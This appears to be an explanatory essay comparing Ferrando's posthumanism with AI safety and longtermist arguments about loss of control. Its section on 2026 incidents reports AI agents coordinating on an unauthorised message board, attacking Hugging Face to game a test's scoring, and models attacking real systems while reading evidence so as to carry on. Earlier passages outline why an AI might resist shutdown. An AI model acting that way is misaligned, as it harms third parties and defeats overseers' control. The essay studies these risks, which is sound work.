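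The people in the queues have the strongest complaint. They never wore the "ontological crown", and they now suffer from damage caused mostly by richer people. But Ferrando cannot let the cities' objection settle the matter, because the fish have interests too, and so might a fishing community on the delta that lost its living when the cities first took the water. Somebody has to speak for the fish, but *Philosophical Posthumanism by Francesca Ferrando*, Philosophy Now's review of the 2019 book, describes the non-human viewpoint as "largely unknowable". The AI has the same difficulty, because most of its information about the river comes from human ecologists.

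Ferrando's principles therefore imply that no single party should decide, but they give very little guidance on how much water the delta should get. Ferrando also challenges "sentiocentrism", the view that sentience is what matters morally. This makes it hard to start from suffering, as most people would, and favour a thirsty child over a dry riverbed because only the child suffers. Alexander Thomas, who reviewed the 2019 book for *Theory, Culture & Society*, warns that denying the importance of sentience could have disastrous ethical consequences as technology develops. The river basin illustrates his concern, because if existing is enough for dignity, then the child, the riverbed and the data centre all have it, and somebody still has to decide how to ration the water.

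The legal rights of nature, which Ferrando discusses in the fourth meditation, may be a better model. Shah mentions the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which received legal rights in 2017. Two human guardians speak for it, one nominated by the government and one by the Māori peoples of the river. An AI could advise guardians like these. The delta might end up with as much water, but the people in the cities could argue about the decision beforehand and have it changed afterwards. This seems closer to what Ferrando means by coexistence than anything a well-meaning AI could do alone.

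### Does compassion come with intelligence?

The AI in both stories is compassionate, but intelligence alone would not make it so. Bostrom defends the orthogonality thesis in *Superintelligence* (2014), which Ferrando cites in the 2020 article. According to this thesis, almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. An AI could understand what a drought does to a river and not care, just as a torturer can understand pain and still inflict it.

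According to the orthogonality thesis, an advanced AI could be cruel or indifferent however intelligent it is, though it won't necessarily be either. Some philosophers reject the thesis because they think a fully rational being would recognise moral truths and act on them. Religious believers don't have to agree with these philosophers. *Will Superintelligence Lead to Spiritual Enhancement?*, a theological article, distinguishes intelligence from love and argues that having more intelligence is not a spiritual achievement.

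Ferrando's argument does not show that an AI with existential awareness in the first sense would reach the second, which is an achievement. Technology is "already aware" only in the first sense, which also applies to a guided missile. Ferrando could answer that the robots in the passage are enlightened, which is different from being intelligent, and that someone who truly realises that they are not separate from the river will not want to poison it. That may be true, but this realisation is awareness in the second sense.

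Ferrando's best defence is that they present the enlightened AI as a possibility, not a forecast. Bostrom's thesis supports this possibility, because if intelligence can go with almost any goal, it can go with compassion. Readers who assume that an AI must be malevolent if it stops obeying have overlooked it.

The defence doesn't cover everything Ferrando has written, however. The 2024 summary contains a flat forecast that technology "will neither destroy nor save humanity". Thomas quotes another forecast from the 2019 book, in which Ferrando writes that posthumanist social practices "will also prevent advanced AI from dualizing" and eventually discriminating against humans. Thomas finds that this borders on the simplistic, which is a fair criticism of the words "will prevent". A weaker version of the claim has some support from experiments by Tice, Radmard and colleagues, in which small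 models made much better choices after training on examples of well-behaved AI. But the researchers wrote those examples for that purpose and measured the result, whereas a society that becomes less dualistic may or may not pass the change on to its machines.

### What Ferrando asks for in practice

On a practical level, Ferrando wants people to think of technology as "eco-technology", which means considering how a device affects the planet before and after anyone uses it. In the 2022 essay, their examples are electronic waste, which harms people, wildlife and land, and the debris that satellites leave in orbit. In the 2020 article, they add the mining of minerals for iPhones and the commercial choice to make new models incompatible with older ones. A manufacturer could act on this now by making phones that last longer.

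Companies trade in personal information, typically without people's agreement or even knowledge. In response, Ferrando wants people to understand how this economy works and to have rights over their data. Shah reports that the book also calls for transparency, accountability and the protection of individual rights, especially where governments could use AI for surveillance. Ferrando treats racist and sexist biases in algorithms as evidence about the society that made them, so correcting the software would not be enough.

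The rule against adopting technology out of fear, which Ferrando applies to Musk's brain implants, also belongs on the list. It has exceptions, such as installing smoke alarms out of fear of fire.

None of these demands depends on believing that technology is aware. Someone who cares only about humans could support all of them, since biased algorithms and the fumes from burning electronics harm humans. This makes the programme easier to adopt, but it also means that the programme's merits are not evidence for the philosophy behind it.

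Human oversight is harder to reconcile with a philosophy that asks people not to be in charge. Two of the editors of the 2022 volume, Max Craglia and Emilia Gómez, see no conflict. In their introduction, they write of a world that is "no longer anthropocentric", and suggest that a humbler view of humanity's place can help people build technologies with transparency and human oversight at their core. Ferrando's support for a regulator also suggests that the two are compatible. A person can supervise a dangerous machine, such as a circular saw, without believing that humans rank above everything else.

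### Reviews of the book

Reviewers liked *The Art of Being Posthuman*. Rozzoni recommends it to both newcomers and specialists and praises its mix of anecdote and aphorism. Maio singles out its clear, accessible language. Shah, the most enthusiastic of them, finds the writing dense but lyrical and suggests that Nepal's law ministry give a copy to every member of parliament. Ferrando's website quotes a 2024 review by Venya Patel that describes the book as "ontologically driven and spiritually charged". The same page has endorsements from other scholars, including Braidotti, Ferrando's former supervisor.

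Their complaints are mild. Maio would have liked a glossary, and footnotes instead of endnotes. Rozzoni regrets that readers have to download the meditation exercises from the publisher's website, but offers this only as a suggestion for future editions. Rozzoni also credits Ferrando with reaching a wide audience "without sacrificing scientific rigor". That is generous, because the book treats machine awareness as settled. None of the three examines whether an AI would in fact become compassionate, or what should happen to people who depend on it if it did.

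The most searching criticism comes from Thomas, who admires the 2019 book but finds that Ferrando never makes clear how a person is supposed to live in a genuinely post-anthropocentric way, or how they can make ethical judgements while playing down the differences between living and non-living things. Thomas also notices that Ferrando's clear prose has a paradoxical effect. When an idea remains hard to grasp, the reader can tell that the concept itself is imprecise.

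## How the view compares with AI safety and longtermism

AI safety researchers have their own argument for why AI systems could take control from people, and Ferrando does not discuss it in the 2022 essay. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had set out a version in 2008, and Bostrom developed it over the following years. In outline:

1. Developers cannot reliably give an AI system the goals they want it to have.
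2. Whatever its goals, a system can usually pursue them better if it stays switched on and has more resources.
3. A capable enough system could secure these things even when people tried to stop it.
4. People could therefore lose control of such a system, and perhaps their lives.

Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding some outputs, rather than writing its goals into it line by line. They hope it learns the goals they had in mind, but it may learn something else that earned the same reward. A school that rewards high marks will similarly produce some pupils who know the subject and some who are good at cheating.

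Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different final goals make the same intermediate steps useful, such as staying on and gaining resources. A system meant to cure malaria and one meant to win at chess will both fail if somebody unplugs them. In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli mentions another such step from Bostrom's work, keeping one's present goals, since a system with new goals would stop pursuing the old ones.

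Suppose a system can end up in any of six situations, and only one of them remains possible once somebody switches it off. If its goals rank the six at random, it has to stay on to reach the top-ranked one in five cases out of six. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in 2021, for idealised agents that always take the best available action. The weak point is the assumption that goals are random, because companies train models on human writing and reward them for being helpful. A system whose main goal was to stop when asked would have no reason to resist being switched off.

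None of the four steps requires humans to rank above anything else. Octopuses would have the same problem if they built a machine they could not control, and so would an AI system that built another AI system. The argument is a warning only if human deaths and loss of freedom are bad. That judgement about human interests doesn't require ranking humans above other beings, just as people can campaign against whaling without thinking whales are superior to other animals.

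The usual presentation of the argument is human-centred in one respect. Sauchelli points out that Bostrom defines superintelligence by comparison with human intelligence, a habit Ferrando criticises in the founders of AI. But using human intelligence as a measure does not rank humans highest, just as engineers measured engines in horsepower without ranking horses above engines. Sauchelli also notes that a system could be dangerous without being superintelligent, so the argument does not need the comparison.

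### What Ferrando disputes

Ferrando's objections concern the "us" who stand to lose control, the assumption that anyone should rule the planet, and the use of fear to sell technology. They count against some conclusions people draw from the safety argument, especially that "humanity" must stay in charge, but not against most of the argument itself.

Ferrando is, if anything, more pessimistic than AI safety researchers about whether developers can give AI good goals, since they hold that an unethical society cannot produce ethical AI. Ferrando's remedy is a better society, which would build better machines. Safety researchers argue that even kind and careful developers could end up with a system whose goals they did not choose, because the difficulty lies in the training method. Ferrando also does not deny that AI could become powerful enough to take control, and their examples of people's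 dependence on machines make this easier to imagine.

A posthumanist could dispute instrumental convergence, although Ferrando has not. The objection might be that an agent which hoards resources and clings to its own survival looks suspiciously like a certain kind of human. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made a similar point in 2017, suggesting that Silicon Valley imagines superintelligence in the image of its own ruthless capitalism. This may well explain why instrumental convergence appeals to some people, but it doesn't refute the idea. A chess program has no greed or sense of self, yet it protects its king because it cannot win if it loses the king.

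### Human intentions and the incidents of 2026

In the essay for Grunert and colleagues, Ferrando suggests that the enemy people fear may be the human intentions behind AI rather than AI itself. This idea can be checked against events in 2026, when AI agents from several companies entered real firms' computer systems during cybersecurity tests.

The largest case involved OpenAI. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research investigated it from outside the company. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, communicated on an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models.

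The agents were apparently trying to pass a test. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of a flaw in the test, so they looked for other ways to get a passing score, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. METR's account is limited because the investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

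This can naturally be read as unintended behaviour, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models acted against the goals of their assigned tasks. The incident is also a small-scale example of instrumental convergence, since agents that aimed only to pass a test sought access, information and allies. But passing a test is far from ruling the planet, so the incident supports the claim about intermediate steps much more than it supports a forecast of AI rule.

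The agents also cooperated well. Some risked spoiling their own task by running experiments to get information for the group. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes AI systems will become safer as they become less individualistic, because the agents' cooperation did nothing to protect Hugging Face.

There is just as much evidence of human failure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, and that staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. About a month earlier, an internal team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI ran the tests with reduced safeguards, and it also found that some of its training had rewarded models for getting around obstacles in ways it had not intended.

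Anthropic's incidents are more useful for deciding between the two readings, because the company changed its mind about them. Four of its models gained access to real systems in tests that were supposed to be simulations. An outside partner built the tests, and a misconfiguration left them connected to the internet. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure, in which the models attacked real targets because they thought these were part of the exercise. That explanation would fit Ferrando's view well.

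After a longer investigation, Anthropic (2026) concluded that the models had also been reckless, and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them carry on. The researchers reran the most serious case, which involved Claude Mythos 5, with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic was investigating itself, though it has agreed to let METR examine the incidents.

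Anthropic nevertheless believes that none of this would have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. The two readings are compatible. If somebody leaves a gate open and a dog bites the postman, the owner is responsible, but the bite still shows that the dog is prone to biting.

Nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic seems to have wanted their models to break into another company, so "intentions" is the wrong word for what went wrong. Ferrando's suggestion works better if it also covers haste, carelessness and commercial pressure, as the rest of the essay implies it should. The broader version is right about a large part of these incidents, but it is no longer an alternative to the safety argument, which starts with developers building systems they cannot reliably steer.

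### What Bostrom's definition protects

Longtermists' concern about AI starts instead from the value of the future. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, argues that on many theories of value even a small reduction in existential risk has enormous value. He cautiously estimates that Earth could support at least 10¹⁶ future human lives. Reducing the risk of losing them by one millionth of one percentage point would then save, on average, 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ lives, or a hundred million.

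The definition of existential risk behind this argument is less human-centred than Ferrando's readers might expect, because it does not mention the human species. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life" too early, or could permanently destroy much of its potential to develop in desirable ways.

Bostrom does not define existential risk consistently. In *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, written for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher Émile P. Torres found a second definition in Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, in which "humankind as a whole" is in danger. Torres adds that the two definitions work differently, because anyone can check whether a species has died out, but people have to agree on what is desirable before they can say whether its potential has been destroyed.

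The broader definition still ranks intelligence very highly. If every intelligent being disappeared but forests and beetles survived, Bostrom would count the future as lost unless intelligence evolved again in time. Other creatures can matter, but mainly as beings for intelligent ones to look after. The forum post *Existential risks are not just about humanity* explains that humanity's potential includes protecting whatever turns out to have value, such as the welfare of other beings. Ferrando could fairly object that this keeps the Great Chain of Being and only opens the top place to intelligent beings other than humans.

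### Digital successors and the meaning of "us"

Some longtermists could accept a future in which digital minds replace humans. If what matters is that there are beings who live well, and a mind on a computer can live as well as one in a brain, then their species and material make no difference. Digital minds might also be far more numerous than humans, because people could copy them and they would not need farmland or breathable air.

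Longtermists also have good reasons for caution. Nobody knows whether digital minds would be conscious, and a universe full of systems that feel nothing would be worthless on their view, however clever those systems were. The change might also be irreversible. And accepting successors in principle doesn't commit anybody to letting them kill people alive now.

Sauchelli asks who "us" refers to when people say that AI could kill us all. Animalists think each person is a living human organism. On that view, a non-biological AI could never be one of us, and a takeover that wiped out humans would always be an existential catastrophe for us. Others think people are essentially minds, partly because many of us would expect to go wherever our brains went in a transplant. If minds can also run on computers, an AI with the right kind of mental life might be one of us, and the death of the last human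 would not necessarily be our extinction.

Many writers on existential risk want a meaning of "us" somewhere in between. Sauchelli quotes Toby Ord, who includes any new moral agents that humans give rise to, and Hilary Greaves, who would not be troubled if humans slowly evolved into a different species. The definition has to include these descendants but exclude a dangerous AI. Requiring biological descent would do that, but transhumanists who hope to survive as uploaded minds would then stop counting as "us" once they were uploaded.

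Sauchelli doubts that any current AI system qualifies, and isn't convinced that a digital system could have our kind of consciousness. But such a system might still deserve moral consideration, as some animals do. This distinction is useful for Ferrando's purposes because it lets people treat a being well without first deciding that it is one of them.

Ferrando uses "we" in both a narrower and a wider sense than Sauchelli. Ferrando divides "us" by power when they ask which humans wear the "ontological crown", but at the end of the essay "we" are part of a planet and expressions of cosmic phenomena. The wider sense is hard to use for thinking about survival. If "we" are everything that exists, we would go extinct only if the universe ended, and the death of every human would only be a change in us.

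### Four possible futures

The differences are easier to see in particular cases, and the table compares four. Ferrando has not discussed these cases, so Ferrando's column is a reconstruction from what they say about primacy, ecology and separateness. The AI safety column covers the concern with keeping AI under control, though many people in that field are also longtermists.

| Case | AI safety | Longtermism | Ferrando (reconstruction) |
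|---|---|---|---|
| Humans die and the biosphere survives | The failure that researchers most want to prevent | Catastrophe, unless other intelligent life takes humanity's place | A terrible loss, but much that has dignity survives |
| Humans live comfortably under AI rule | Loss of control, however pleasant | Catastrophe if it permanently limits what people can become | Wrong, because machines now have the primacy that humans had |
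| Flourishing digital minds replace humans | Failure if people did not choose it | Disputed, and some would call it a success | Unclear, since both the digital minds and the people they replaced have dignity |
| Humans keep control and the biosphere collapses | AI control has not failed | Catastrophe if it permanently ruins civilisation's prospects | Catastrophe, and one that human-centredness helped to cause |

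Ferrando's view adds the most in the last case. Suppose that people survive the collapse in sealed cities, with AI systems that do exactly as they are told. An engineer who worries only about control would have no objection, because an AI that strips a rainforest for a mining company is obeying its instructions. A longtermist would object if the damage made the long-run future worse or if animal welfare carried enough weight, while Ferrando can object to the destruction itself.

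The two views are closer on comfortable AI rule than the table suggests. Sauchelli notes that some philosophers already count loss of autonomy as a way humanity might fail to survive, and Ferrando would agree that comfort is not enough. But Ferrando would also have to ask for whom the new regime was worse. Somebody who has always lived under rulers they did not choose might prefer a competent AI to a brutal government, and they couldn't use the principle that nobody should have primacy to choose between the two.

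Ferrando's view is least helpful on whether it would be a loss if digital minds peacefully replaced humans. It holds that such minds would have dignity but no claim to supremacy, but it offers no way to answer this question. Longtermists disagree about the answer, but they at least know what they would need to find out, starting with whether the digital minds are conscious.

### Other critics

Braidotti, Ferrando's former supervisor, is more concrete about power. In *Posthuman Ethics for AI* (2025), she identifies the danger as a business model that concentrates technology in the hands of a few companies and their owners. She distrusts appeals to "the defence of humanity" for much the same reason that Ferrando asks which humans could lose the crown. She also asks who would get enhancements and who would choose them. Her alternatives include open access, decentralised networks and community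 projects.

Braidotti also criticises transhumanists for their "long termism", which she thinks leads them to neglect environmental damage and the social effects of technology. The criticism fits billionaires who want to settle Mars, but it fits longtermists who work on AI less well, because many of them expect the danger within their own lifetimes.

In *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, a chapter of their book *Calamity Theory*, Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods complain that existential risk researchers never discuss what "existential" means. They return to the word's older philosophical sense and argue that reducing existential risk makes sense only in concrete situations of suffering, such as racism and economic oppression. This claim is too strong, because it would be sensible to deflect an asteroid due to arrive in thirty years even though nobody is suffering from it yet. Schuster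 and Woods concede that existential thought won't prevent catastrophes on its own.

Torres later became one of longtermism's best-known critics. Their main worry is that when people weigh the present against trillions of possible future lives, almost any present suffering can look small. They often quote Bostrom's remark that the worst disasters so far, including the world wars, were "mere ripples" in the larger picture. This criticism challenges longtermism more directly than anything in Ferrando's essay, because it disputes how longtermists weigh present lives against future ones. But it has little bearing on the loss-of-control argument, since a person who cares only about people alive today has plenty of reason to worry about an AI that could kill them.

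### Regulation and racing

Despite these differences, Ferrando and many safety researchers want some of the same things. Braidotti, like Ferrando, supports regulation, and suggests the European Commission's proposals as a model. Anthropic, which builds AI systems, concluded from its own incidents that alignment and security have to mature faster than AI's capabilities, and it supports coordinated and verifiable limits on the pace of development.

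They can also both oppose technological races. Ferrando says fear should never drive technology, as it does when a company builds a dangerous system because it is afraid a rival will build it first. Schuster and Woods similarly reject an endless race for defensive weapons. Safety researchers dislike races for the more practical reason that companies in a hurry have less time for testing and are more likely to ignore a warning like the one OpenAI received in June.

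Safety researchers and Ferrando would probably give a regulator different work. Safety researchers would start with what the most capable models do when a test goes wrong, while Ferrando would add the mines, the electronic waste and the trade in personal data. A regulator with enough staff could do both, but one with a small budget would have to choose, and an agency that spent it all on phones would not have dealt with the agents that attacked Hugging Face.
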